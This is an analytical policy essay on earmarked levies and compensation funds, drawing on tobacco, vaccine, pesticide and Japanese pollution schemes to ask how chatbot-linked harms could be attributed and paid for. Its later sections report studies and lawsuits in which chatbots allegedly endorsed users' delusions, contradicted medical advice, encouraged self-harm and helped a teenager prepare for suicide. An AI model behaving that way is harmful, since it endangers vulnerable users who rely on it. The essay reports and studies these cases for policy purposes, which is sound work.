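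Before April 2025, British gambling companies chose how much to give for research and treatment, and some gave as little as £1. The levy is now compulsory, and the companies do not control the money, most of which goes through the National Health Service and other public bodies. Of these schemes, Britain's is the closest to a levy on AI companies, because it takes a share of revenue that varies with the type of product and is higher for online casinos than for bingo halls. The levy is too new to have shown any effect on gambling harm.

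The negotiators of the opioid settlements had the tobacco record in mind. The largest agreements, with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, require at least 85% of the money to be spent on a list of approved uses. Some states added their own enforcement. Arizona's plan, as described in Troutman Pepper's *From Tobacco to Opioids, Oil, and Social Media* (2021), gives 56% of the money to local governments and authorises lawsuits against any that spend it for other purposes.

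Even these rules leave room for substitution. KFF Health News reported that Scott County, Indiana, used more than $250,000 of opioid settlement money for the salaries of its health director and ambulance staff, then spent the freed money on an ambulance and a reserve fund. Paying ambulance crews plausibly counts as an approved use, so the county may have broken no rule. Reporters and researchers who tracked the first $6 billion in settlement money found that governments had spent or committed about a third by the end of 2023 and set aside another third. They could not trace the rest. Overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but the drug supply was changing and the overdose antidote naloxone had become easier to get, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to settlement spending.

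Colorado's gun tax addresses harm done by a product's users, like the harm done when a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal from someone. Most buyers who pay the tax will never hurt anyone. The services it funds help victims whether or not the police have found the culprit or the weapon, and they also help victims of crimes that involved no gun. The older and larger federal excise on guns pays for wildlife conservation instead. Colorado's voters approved their tax partly to replace shrinking grants from the Crime Victims Fund, so it may do more to keep existing services open than to add new ones.

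### The economists' case for and against

The argument for earmarking is mainly political. Smith and Hellowell (2023), in *Managing the politics of earmarked health taxes*, found consistent evidence that the public supports health taxes more when governments credibly promise to spend the money on health. Resolve to Save Lives argues that in practice the choice is often between an earmarked tax and no tax. An earmark also protects a service from yearly budget bargaining, which matters for services that take years to build. It also lets the public compare what the levy raised with what the programme spent.

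Critics of government growth draw a less flattering conclusion from the popularity of earmarked taxes. The Mercatus Center explains that politicians who cannot pass a general tax increase can earmark one for schools or highways, then move existing school money elsewhere. Voters who expected the tax to improve schools have then funded a larger overall budget instead.

The standard economic objection is that a levy's revenue has no natural connection to the need for the service. Suppose a 1% levy on AI revenue raises $500 million but the best programmes can use only $200 million. The fund must spend the other $300 million on worse programmes or let it accumulate. If AI revenue doubles the next year, so does the budget, even if the harm has not changed.

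*Earmarking for Health*, a 2017 World Health Organization paper by Cashin, Sparkes and Bloom, concluded that most earmarks are unlikely to bring a large and lasting increase in the priority governments give to health. It found that earmarks worked better when they were closer to ordinary budgeting, with broader purposes and more flexible links between revenue and spending. In a 2023 presentation, Cashin recommended "release valves", which let a government move some of the money in an emergency, and clauses that end the earmark unless legislators renew it. Ghana's experience shows the danger of too much flexibility. The country reserves a 2.5% levy for national health insurance, but the treasury cut its other contributions and a 2017 law capped what the insurer could receive. The World Bank found that the earmark ended up reducing health funding. Ghana lifted the cap in 2025.

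The evidence seems to favour different earmarking rules for different uses of an AI levy. Treatment is part of a large health system whose budget the legislature will adjust whatever the law says, so a soft earmark loses little compared with a strict one. A small programme that no other budget pays for, like Thailand's foundation, benefits more from dedicated funding, and a mistake in funding it costs less.

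### Services and monitoring for AI harms

A crisis counsellor can help a caller, and a clinic can treat a depressed teenager, without knowing whether a chatbot made things worse. But most of the help then goes to people whom AI did not harm.

In the earlier example, a state spends $500 million a year on young people's mental health, and chatbots account for about $19 million of that. If a course of therapy costs $2,000, a $19 million levy would pay for about 9,500 courses. If the state offered them to every young person in need, fewer than 400 would go to patients who were ill because of a chatbot. This is a reasonable way to repair the damage to public health, since the state would treat about as many extra patients as the chatbots created, but it is very poor redress for those particular patients.

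Psychotherapy modestly helps children and adolescents. The psychologist John Weisz and colleagues pooled 447 randomised trials spanning half a century. A young person who received treatment had a 63% chance of doing better than one in a comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit was larger for anxiety and smaller for depression.

Some American states already charge a levy to fund crisis lines. A 2020 federal law lets states add a monthly fee to phone bills for 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and reserves the revenue for it. Washington state charges 40 cents a month per phone line. The evidence for the service is encouraging but limited. Researchers led by Madelyn Gould randomly assigned 17 crisis centres to train their counsellors in a suicide prevention method sooner or later, and listened to 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counsellor were less suicidal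 and less depressed by the end of the call than those who reached an untrained one. It is harder to establish whether the lines prevent deaths, because a trial that turned suicidal callers away would be unethical.

Money can help fraud victims without proof that a criminal used AI. The FBI runs a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before the thieves withdraw them. In 2023 it acted on 3,008 cases involving $758 million, and the banks froze $538 million, or 71%. Banks might have stopped some of the transfers without the FBI, and victims who wait weeks to report a theft are much less likely to benefit. A levy could therefore sensibly fund more staff and faster reporting, which would help people deceived by a cloned voice as much as those deceived by an ordinary letter.

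Public education is a riskier use of the money, though a popular one. In the 1990s most American school districts invited police officers to teach D.A.R.E., an anti-drug course, and controlled studies found it had little or no effect on drug use. The evidence for phone-free schools, which the Meta agreement suggests, is weak so far. A 2025 comparison of 30 English secondary schools, with 1,227 pupils, found that mental wellbeing was no better where schools restricted phones. The study compared schools at a single point in time, so it cannot rule out a benefit, but it gives a state little reason to spend heavily on phone-free schools.

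Incident reporting has worked better where investigators can follow up the reports. In 1999 the US system for reporting bad reactions to vaccines received 15 reports of a dangerous folding of the bowel in babies who had received a new vaccine against rotavirus. Officials suspended the vaccine less than a year after its approval, and later studies confirmed a risk of roughly one extra case per 10,000 babies. The reports alone could not prove that the vaccine was responsible, but they gave researchers a specific risk to investigate using vaccination records.

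A register of chatbot incidents would need equally precise records, including the model version, the date and the conversation. The companies hold most of this information. A levy could pay for the register's staff, but the law would also have to require companies to share the records, with protection for users' privacy. Without that requirement, the database of mental health incidents that Faivre and Cen suggest would depend on families and journalists, as the existing repositories of AI failures largely do.

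Exposure studies would show how much harm there is, which counts of reports cannot do. They would also cost little compared with the likely revenue. Suppose 10% of young people who do not use chatbots become depressed in a given year, compared with 11% of those who do. Researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At $500 a person, the study would cost $15 million a year, while a 1% levy on $100 billion of AI services would raise $1 billion.

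Even in a large sample, unhappy people may be more likely to choose chatbots. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring people's mood before they start using a chatbot and following them for years. They can also run experiments. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and found a small improvement in wellbeing, about 0.09 standard deviations. A similar experiment with adults who use companion chatbots would be possible now, although four weeks is too short to reveal a harm that takes years to develop.

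## Paying victims without proof of individual cause

A fund can pay people without asking what caused each illness if officials can apply a rule to records. The rule might cover everyone who has a certain disease and worked with a certain chemical for ten years. Under any such rule, the fund will pay some people whom the product did not harm and refuse some whom it did. The number of these errors depends mostly on the *relative risk*, which is how many times more common a harm is among exposed people than among comparable unexposed people.

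### From relative risk to probability

If 100 in every 10,000 unexposed people develop a disease and the relative risk is RR, then 100 × RR in every 10,000 exposed people develop it. The exposure accounts for the extra 100 × (RR − 1) cases. Dividing the extra cases by all cases among exposed people gives the *probability of causation*, (RR − 1) ÷ RR. This is the chance that a randomly chosen exposed patient is one of the extra cases.

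Lung cancer in long-term smokers has a relative risk of roughly 20. If 100 people in a group would fall ill without the exposure, 2,000 fall ill with it at that relative risk. The exposure caused 1,900 of those cases, so the probability that it caused any one patient's illness is 95%. At a relative risk of 2, the exposure caused 100 of 200 cases, or 50%. At 1.2, it caused 20 of 120, or about 17%. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not will therefore look for a relative risk above 2, unless the patient has other evidence.

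The formula can understate how many people an exposure has hurt, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s. It counts extra cases but misses cases that the exposure brought forward. If 100 people in a group would have developed a disease at 70 and an exposure makes them develop it at 60, a researcher who counts cases up to age 80 finds 100 in the exposed group and 100 in the unexposed group. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure cost each of the 100 ten healthy years. If an exposure never protects anyone, the formula gives only a minimum, and ordinary population figures cannot show how much higher the true figure is.

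The formula also averages over users whose risks differ. If 5% of users face five times the usual risk and the rest face no extra risk, the relative risk for all users is 1.2. With a usual risk of 1%, 10,000 users would include 120 patients, 25 of them in the vulnerable group, and the product would have caused 20 of those 25 cases. Paying only the vulnerable patients, if they could be identified, would compensate a case caused by the product four times out of five, compared with one time in six if every patient were paid.

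### Full payment or a share for everyone

Like a court, a fund can pay a patient's full loss if the probability of causation exceeds 50% and nothing otherwise. It can instead pay every patient a share of the loss equal to that probability. The table compares the two rules for 10,000 exposed people, with a loss of $100,000 per patient.

| Relative risk | Patients | Caused by the exposure | Full payment above 50% | Proportional payment |
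|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,900 | $200 million; 100 people wrongly paid | $95,000 each, $190 million in all |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | Nothing; 100 people wrongly refused | $50,000 each, $10 million in all |
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | Nothing; 20 people wrongly refused | About $16,700 each, $2 million in all |

The threshold makes the fund's payments very sensitive to small changes in an estimate. At a relative risk of 2, the probability is exactly 50%, so the fund pays nobody. At 2.1, it pays all 210 patients a total of $21 million for $11 million of harm. Researchers often cannot tell 1.9 from 2.1, and both the industry and the patients would have strong reasons to dispute the estimate.

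Proportional payment always costs the industry the amount of harm it did, which suits a levy meant to price that harm. But almost everyone receives the wrong sum. At a relative risk of 1.2, the 100 patients the product did not harm receive $1.67 million between them, and the 20 it did harm receive $0.33 million. These errors total $3.3 million, compared with $2 million if the fund applies the threshold and refuses everyone, but under the threshold the victims bear the entire error.

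Small awards are also expensive to administer. If checking a claim costs $3,000, then at a relative risk of 1.02 the check costs more than the award, which is about $1,960. Most real schemes pay in full but restrict eligibility. They require heavy exposure, a severe diagnosis or a short interval between exposure and diagnosis, which selects a group with a higher relative risk than exposed people in general.

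### Vaccines and the value of a date

The excise-funded US vaccine programme relies on the time between vaccination and illness. Suppose an illness strikes one person in a million every day for reasons unrelated to vaccines, and a vaccine causes nine more cases per million doses, all within three days. Over a year, a million vaccinated people have 374 cases instead of 365, so the probability that the vaccine caused a given case is about 2%. In the first three days they have 12 cases instead of 3, and the probability is 75%. The programme can use such windows because medical records show the day of the injection.

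One listed injury is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that begins within minutes or a few hours. Very few people would have one by chance so soon after an injection, so the programme's *presumption* that the vaccine caused it is seldom wrong. For unlisted injuries, claimants must provide a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

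By August 2026 people had filed 30,096 petitions. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 13,310 that ended in compensation and 13,360 in dismissal. The programme has paid about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and the award for a death is $250,000. Nearly a third of the dismissals came in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, after the programme's judges, called special masters, had rejected test cases alleging that vaccines cause autism.

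Claimants now do much better. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) shows that the vaccine injury programme compensated 1,452 of the 1,713 petitions it decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or 85%. Yet about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The vaccine injury table resolves the easy cases, and lawyers negotiate many of the rest. Compensation is still rare, at about two people per million doses from 2006 to 2024, although HRSA's summary rounds this to one.

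COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme that sets a much harder test, requiring "compelling" scientific evidence, and offers no hearing before a judge. By June 2026, officials had decided 8,004 of the 14,760 claims for all the products it covers, found 149 eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Many claims were refused because of missing records or missed deadlines, so the stricter standard explains only part of the gap.

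A table also gives power to whoever can change it. The health secretary added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing them, but later withdrew it. The Congressional Research Service mentions press speculation that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism. In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

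Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, but the presumption would apply anyway. About 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis, or more than 110,000 children from each year's births. If a tenth of them met the table's time limit and received the programme's average award of about $378,000, awards would total $4.4 billion a year. The trust fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). Presuming causation for a common condition can therefore empty a fund even if the product never causes that condition.

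The programme is also slow, although it was meant to be quicker than a lawsuit. Petitions take two to three years on average. Claimants filed 1,301 petitions in the 2025 fiscal year, 62% more than ten years earlier, but the law still allows only eight special masters.

### Canada's smokers

Canada's payments to smokers grew out of a class action in Quebec. The three cigarette companies that lost it entered court protection from their creditors in 2019, and the plans that ended that protection took effect in August 2025. The settlement is worth C$32.5 billion, according to *Historic tobacco industry CCAA plans implemented* (2025) by Davies, a law firm that acted in the case. Insurance Portal's *Compensation for smokers of at least 87600 cigarettes who developed a disease* gives the smokers' share as C$4.119 billion under the Quebec plan and C$2.521 billion under a national plan, together about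 a fifth of the total. Most of the rest goes to governments.

To qualify under the national plan, a person must have smoked at least 87,600 of the companies' cigarettes (a pack of 20 a day for 12 years) between 1950 and 20 November 1998, according to Tobacco Claims Canada, the official claims site. They must also have been diagnosed with lung cancer, throat cancer, or severe emphysema or chronic obstructive lung disease between 8 March 2015 and 8 March 2019, and have been alive on 8 March 2019.

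The smoking threshold comes from the Quebec case. In 2015 Justice Brian Riordan relied on epidemiological evidence to hold that smoking had probably caused the disease in a patient who had smoked that much. The plans built this finding into their claim form. Shops kept no records of what each person smoked, so the claims site provides a calculator that applicants can use to estimate their own total.

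The national plan pays at most C$60,000 for lung or throat cancer and C$18,000 for the other lung diseases, according to CNW's *If you smoked regularly before Nov 20 1998* (2025). The Quebec plan pays up to C$100,000. It pays 20% less to people who started smoking from 1976 onwards, because Riordan held that they should have known more about the danger and shared the blame. At C$60,000 each, the national plan's money would cover about 42,000 cancer patients. The national plan opened for claims on 3 September 2025, and the Quebec plan stopped taking claims on 31 August 2026.

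These conditions make the cost predictable but lead to some arbitrary refusals. A smoker who fell ill in April 2019 receives nothing, however strong the case. Heart disease is not on the list, although smoking causes a large share of it. It is also common among people who never smoked, so the probability that smoking caused any one patient's illness is much lower than with lung cancer.

### French farmers

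France has had a fund for people made ill by pesticides since 2020. Its money comes from the contributions that already insure workers against accidents and occupational disease, and from a tax on pesticide sales, which rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. According to a parliamentary report from the Assemblée nationale, the tax pays for groups that ordinary insurance covered badly or not at all: self-employed farmers, whose compensation it tops up; farmers who retired before compulsory accident insurance existed; and children exposed before birth. Fonds d'indemnisation des victimes de pesticides (2024), the fund's annual report, covers the children's claims separately, and a special commission decides them.

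For workers, the fund uses France's tables of occupational diseases. A farm worker who has Parkinson's disease or prostate cancer and has worked with pesticides for ten years is generally presumed to have fallen ill because of that work. A worker who doesn't meet all the tables' conditions can apply to a committee of experts. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, a fund representative told a committee of inquiry that about 30% of claims had taken that route and 30% of those had succeeded. Awards follow a fixed scale instead of each person's actual loss.

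The Parkinson's rule is more generous than a court would be. In 2012 Marianne van der Mark and colleagues pooled dozens of studies and found a relative risk of about 1.6 for people exposed to pesticides, which implies a 38% probability of causation. Ten years of regular farm work may well carry a higher risk than the average exposure in those studies. Still, the table reflects both a scientific judgment and a political decision to give farmers the benefit of the doubt.

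Few people have used the fund so far. According to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, it received 958 claims in 2024, 43% more than the year before, while government inspectors had estimated about 10,000 potential victims in the farming population. People who live beside sprayed fields cannot claim, because the scheme grew out of workplace insurance. Studies suggest that spraying can affect their health too, according to a bill before the Assemblée nationale, but nobody has a record of what they breathed in.

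### Japan's pollution patients

Japan faced the harder problem of compensating people for asthma and bronchitis, which are common everywhere and look the same whatever causes them. Residents of the port city of Yokkaichi began to have breathing problems soon after a petrochemical complex went into full operation in 1959. The city started paying for certified patients' health care in 1965 but soon could not afford it. Under a 1969 national law, industry and government took over the medical costs and shared them.

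In 1967, nine patients in Japan sued six companies, though they could not show which company's smoke had made any of them ill. In July 1972 the court accepted epidemiological evidence that sulphur dioxide explained the high rate of asthma in the area, and held all six companies liable together for 86 million yen. Osaka (2020), in *Reevaluating the Role of the Tort Liability System in Japan*, reports that the companies did not appeal and settled with another 140 patients. Companies across industrial Japan could now expect similar suits, and in September 1973 parliament passed a much broader compensation law.

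Under the 1973 law, people qualified for air pollution compensation if they had lived or worked in a designated area for a minimum period and had chronic bronchitis, asthma, asthmatic bronchitis, emphysema or their after-effects. Officials then treated pollution as the cause without looking into smoking, family history or other possible causes. Patients received medical care and a disability pension, and their families could receive a survivors' pension, a lump sum and funeral costs.

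The government still had to assess causation, but for each area instead of each patient. It designated areas where sulphur dioxide levels were high and respiratory symptoms were roughly two to three times as common as their natural rate. For those ratios, the formula gives a probability of causation of 50% to 67%, so pollution had probably caused at least half of the cases at the start. Doctors on local panels only had to confirm each applicant's diagnosis and residence. In Sakai, a city next to Osaka, officials have approved 6,247 applications and refused 406 since the scheme began.

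Minamata disease, mercury poisoning caused by the chemical company Chisso, shows how much work the presumption saved. Under the same law, each applicant had to prove a link between their symptoms and the poison. This should have been easier because the disease has a specific cause and a known polluter. But Chisso ran into financial trouble, and in 1977 the environment agency tightened the criteria to require a combination of symptoms. Kumamoto prefecture certified 298 people and rejected 40 in 1973. In 1980 it certified 51, rejected 800 and left 4,416 waiting. Courts later found that many of the rejected applicants had the disease, and the litigation continued for decades.

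#### Who paid

Industry paid 80% of the cost of the air pollution benefits through a charge on sulphur oxide emissions, and a vehicle tax paid the other 20%. Matsuno and Ueta explain in *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan* that officials set the charge by forecasting the next year's benefits and dividing industry's share by the previous year's emissions. If industry's share is 80 billion yen and emissions were 800 million cubic metres, the charge is 100 yen per cubic metre. If emissions then halve and industry's share rises to 100 billion yen, the charge becomes 250 yen.

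Clean-up rules, cheaper natural gas and a shift away from heavy industry cut Japan's emissions, and by the 1981 fiscal year 98.9% of measuring points met the national standard for sulphur. But the number of certified patients rose from 53,414 in 1976 to 98,694 in 1986, because chronic illness lasts for years and more people applied as they heard of the scheme. By 1987 plants in designated areas were paying 741 to 1,877 yen per kilogram of sulphur dioxide, compared with 339 yen under Sweden's sulphur tax in 1991.

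The charge contributed little to the clean-up, at least at large plants. At a power station near Osaka in 1975, it would have made it worthwhile to cut sulphur emissions only to about 15 cubic metres per kilolitre of fuel, but a pollution agreement with the prefecture had already brought them down to 0.95. Matsuno and Ueta found a possible effect from about 1980 on smaller plants, which faced looser rules.

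The charge was also badly matched to blame. Current emitters paid for illness that earlier smoke had caused, and nobody paid for emitting nitrogen oxides, although these may damage lungs too. Companies in designated areas were supposed to pay at least half of industry's cost, and the government set their rate at nine times the rate elsewhere. But they cut emissions faster than others, so their share fell below half from 1979 and eventually to about a third, with the rest coming from plants in places with no certified patients.

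#### Why admissions stopped

The government's advisers concluded in 1986 that air pollution was no longer the main cause of asthma. Parliament amended the law in September 1987, and on 1 March 1988 all 41 areas lost their designation. People with certificates kept their benefits, but nobody else could join. The number of patients peaked that year at 107,207.

The formula supports much of the advisers' reasoning. Where cleaner air has lowered the relative risk from 2.5 to 1.2, pollution causes only 20 of every 120 new cases, yet the old rule would still compensate all 120 patients in full. The designation was a reasonable estimate in 1974, but the areas stayed on the list as the air improved. Industry had a strong reason to make this argument because it faced a rising charge on shrinking emissions.

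The objection is that the advisers looked at the wrong pollutant. Sulphur had fallen, but traffic had grown, and people beside main roads were exposed to more diesel exhaust than the average resident. In January 2000 a court in Kobe found that diesel soot had caused asthma in people living within 50 metres of a highway in Amagasaki. A 2007 settlement in Tokyo led to free asthma treatment in the city, partly funded by carmakers. The government could have redrawn the areas around busy roads. Instead it abolished them all, so people who fell ill later had to sue and faced the same difficulty over proof that the 1973 law was meant to remove.

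About 8,100 operators of smoke-emitting plants still pay the charge, 38 years after the scheme stopped admitting new patients, and it covers 80% of the benefits, according to *The charge for pollution load* by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. In Sakai, 877 of 6,533 patients remained at the end of July 2026, according to Sakai City's *公害健康被害認定状況* (2026). Most of the others, 3,739 people, had died, and only 70 had recovered or withdrawn.

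Individual cause matters again for those deaths, because survivors' benefits depend on whether the certified disease killed the patient. In September 2025 a medical panel in Chiba, east of Tokyo, awarded 100% of the benefit in one case. In May 2026 it awarded 50% in another, after finding that the disease had contributed to the death without being its direct cause, according to the minutes in Chiba City's *第６０４回千葉市公害健康被害認定審査会議事要旨* (2026). It awarded nothing in a third case that August. These payments are proportional, but doctors set each one by judging an individual patient's records. A panel can do that more easily for an occasional death than for 100,000 living patients.

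### What the schemes had in common

| Scheme | Defined exposure | Listed harm | Source of the background rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccines | A dated injection | Named injuries within set periods | Studies of vaccinated and unvaccinated people |
| Canadian tobacco | 87,600 cigarettes by November 1998 | Two cancers and severe lung disease | Decades of studies of nonsmokers |
| French pesticides | Work with pesticides, often for ten years | Diseases in the occupational tables | Studies of farmers and other people |
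| Japanese air pollution | Residence or work in a designated area | Four respiratory diseases | Surveys of symptoms in cleaner places |

Each of these schemes replaced the question of individual cause with facts that a clerk or a doctor could check. The US black lung fund for coal miners similarly uses years spent underground. These facts can be rough measures of exposure, as when a Japanese patient's address stood in for the air that person had breathed, but they must separate people who were exposed from people who were not. A rule based on address does this only while the pollution stays roughly within the mapped area.

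The background rate is the hardest of the three to obtain. Claim forms do not include it, so researchers have to measure it in a comparable group of unexposed people. Japan could survey towns without heavy industry, and tobacco researchers could study people who had never smoked. Officials also have to keep measuring the rate once it is known. Payments for pollution continued under the Japanese rule after the sulphur had gone, and payments for autism could begin under the American table even if no vaccine had caused it.

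## Which AI harms could be attributed well enough to pay for

*Attribution* means linking a harm to the product, system or company that caused it. To attribute harm across a whole group of victims, a fund's administrators need to know who was harmed, which AI system contributed, how often the same harm happens without AI, and how long it takes to appear after exposure (its *latency*). They could learn all of this more easily for some AI harms than a tobacco fund can for lung cancer, but for others, such as the loss of entry-level jobs, they could not even list the victims. Harm linked to chatbots falls between these two cases.

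### Self-harm and delusions linked to chatbots

The victims are usually identifiable, because a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode tends to leave a medical record. The background rate is much harder to establish, since distress is common and distressed people seek out chatbots.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot. About 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to the US government's yearly health survey, but a yearly share of Americans is not comparable with a weekly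 share of users worldwide.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures a lot because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 800 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It flags about 1,800 people, more than half of them wrongly. If it wrongly flags two in every 1,000, the total rises to about 2,800, although no more users are at risk.

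Researchers in Denmark searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients, or about one in 1,400, often by reinforcing delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, expects the true number to be far higher, because the team could find only the cases that staff had written down. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, and the researchers stress that the study does not prove causation.

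*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that users and people close to them had sent to a support group. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. About a third of the people affected had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. Everyone who reported believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

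Two clinicians rated each report separately, and they disagreed 29% of the time on whether it described delusions and 26% of the time on whether a new mental illness had begun. The reports were brief, and a doctor with full medical records would do better. But a fund that paid for delusions linked to chatbots would still face many disputes about diagnosis before it could consider whether a chatbot was the cause.

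#### Experiments and long studies

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) studied 12,365 French adults, asking a randomly chosen group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group enjoyed the conversations, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

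This is good evidence that chatbots can lower people's average mood. A fund could not use it to work out how many people became ill, because a month of slightly lower average mood could mean a few severe cases or none. The researchers also never see the conversations under the design in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), so they cannot tell which kinds cause the harm.

Other studies are more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companionship apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with first-year students. Those who texted with a chatbot felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote a diary entry, but only students who texted another student became less lonely.

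Chatbot use and loneliness also seem to cause each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On one measure, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier later. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not lead to less connection.

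#### Why a time limit works badly

Time limits like those in the vaccine programme would be little use for chatbots, because many people use one every day, so any illness they develop begins soon after exposure. Psychotic disorders start in roughly 27 of every 100,000 people a year, so a million daily users would have about 270 new cases a year even if chatbots were harmless. If daily use caused 27 more, all 297 patients would have used a chatbot shortly before falling ill. A time limit would exclude none of them, and the chance that the chatbot caused any one case would be only about 9%.

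A fund could instead date the exposure from a sudden jump in use. If 100,000 people a year went from minutes a day to hours a day, about seven would develop psychosis in the next three months anyway. If the jump caused another 14 cases, a number invented for illustration, the chatbot would have caused two thirds of the 21. This approach fits what clinicians describe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a risk that builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. In one published case, a man with no psychiatric history became severely manic over eight weeks of intense use.

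The weakness of this approach is that sleeplessness and frantic activity are early symptoms of mania, so some people may use a chatbot heavily because they are already falling ill. Young adults at elevated risk of psychosis are no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but they are more likely to use it intensively. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

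### How the private suits argue causation

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, and early in 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Tech Justice Law filed four more in October and expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

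The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT guided his preparations for his death and offered to help write a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They also say it isolated him from the people he loved. OpenAI says the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's report of the same title (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

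Under Californian law, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this test to a 1991 decision of the state's supreme court. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so an earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. But conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main question in Raine's case is therefore whether he would have died anyway. OpenAI uses evidence about earlier years to suggest that he might have, while the family relies on what the chatbot said in the last months.

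A man with bipolar disorder raises the same question in a suit reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He alleges that the chatbot worsened his existing delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. He needs to show only that it made his illness worse, but a court or a fund would then have to decide by how much. Doctors face the same difficulty. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose psychosis they attributed to drugs, although a chatbot had reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

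Causation is even harder to prove when the user hurts someone else, as in one of the coordinated cases, which concerns a murder-suicide. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a federal wrongful death case, Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

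Juries may never hear these arguments. In the first prominent case, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, the judge let most claims against Character.AI proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company and Google then agreed in January 2026 to settle that suit and several others, so no court decided what had caused those deaths.

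### Chat logs and cigarette counts

In one respect, AI exposure is much easier to prove than smoking. A Canadian smoker who wants compensation has to estimate how many cigarettes he smoked before 1998. A chatbot company can have a record of when each conversation took place, how long it lasted, which model answered and the full text.

Researchers have begun to use such records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers nearly 400,000 messages supplied by 19 users, or about 21,000 each, according to the OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026). The researchers found that chatbots had often encouraged self-harm or reinforced delusions. These 19 people cannot represent ordinary users, because they came to the researchers' attention after something had gone wrong, but no smoking study ever had such a detailed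 record of exposure.

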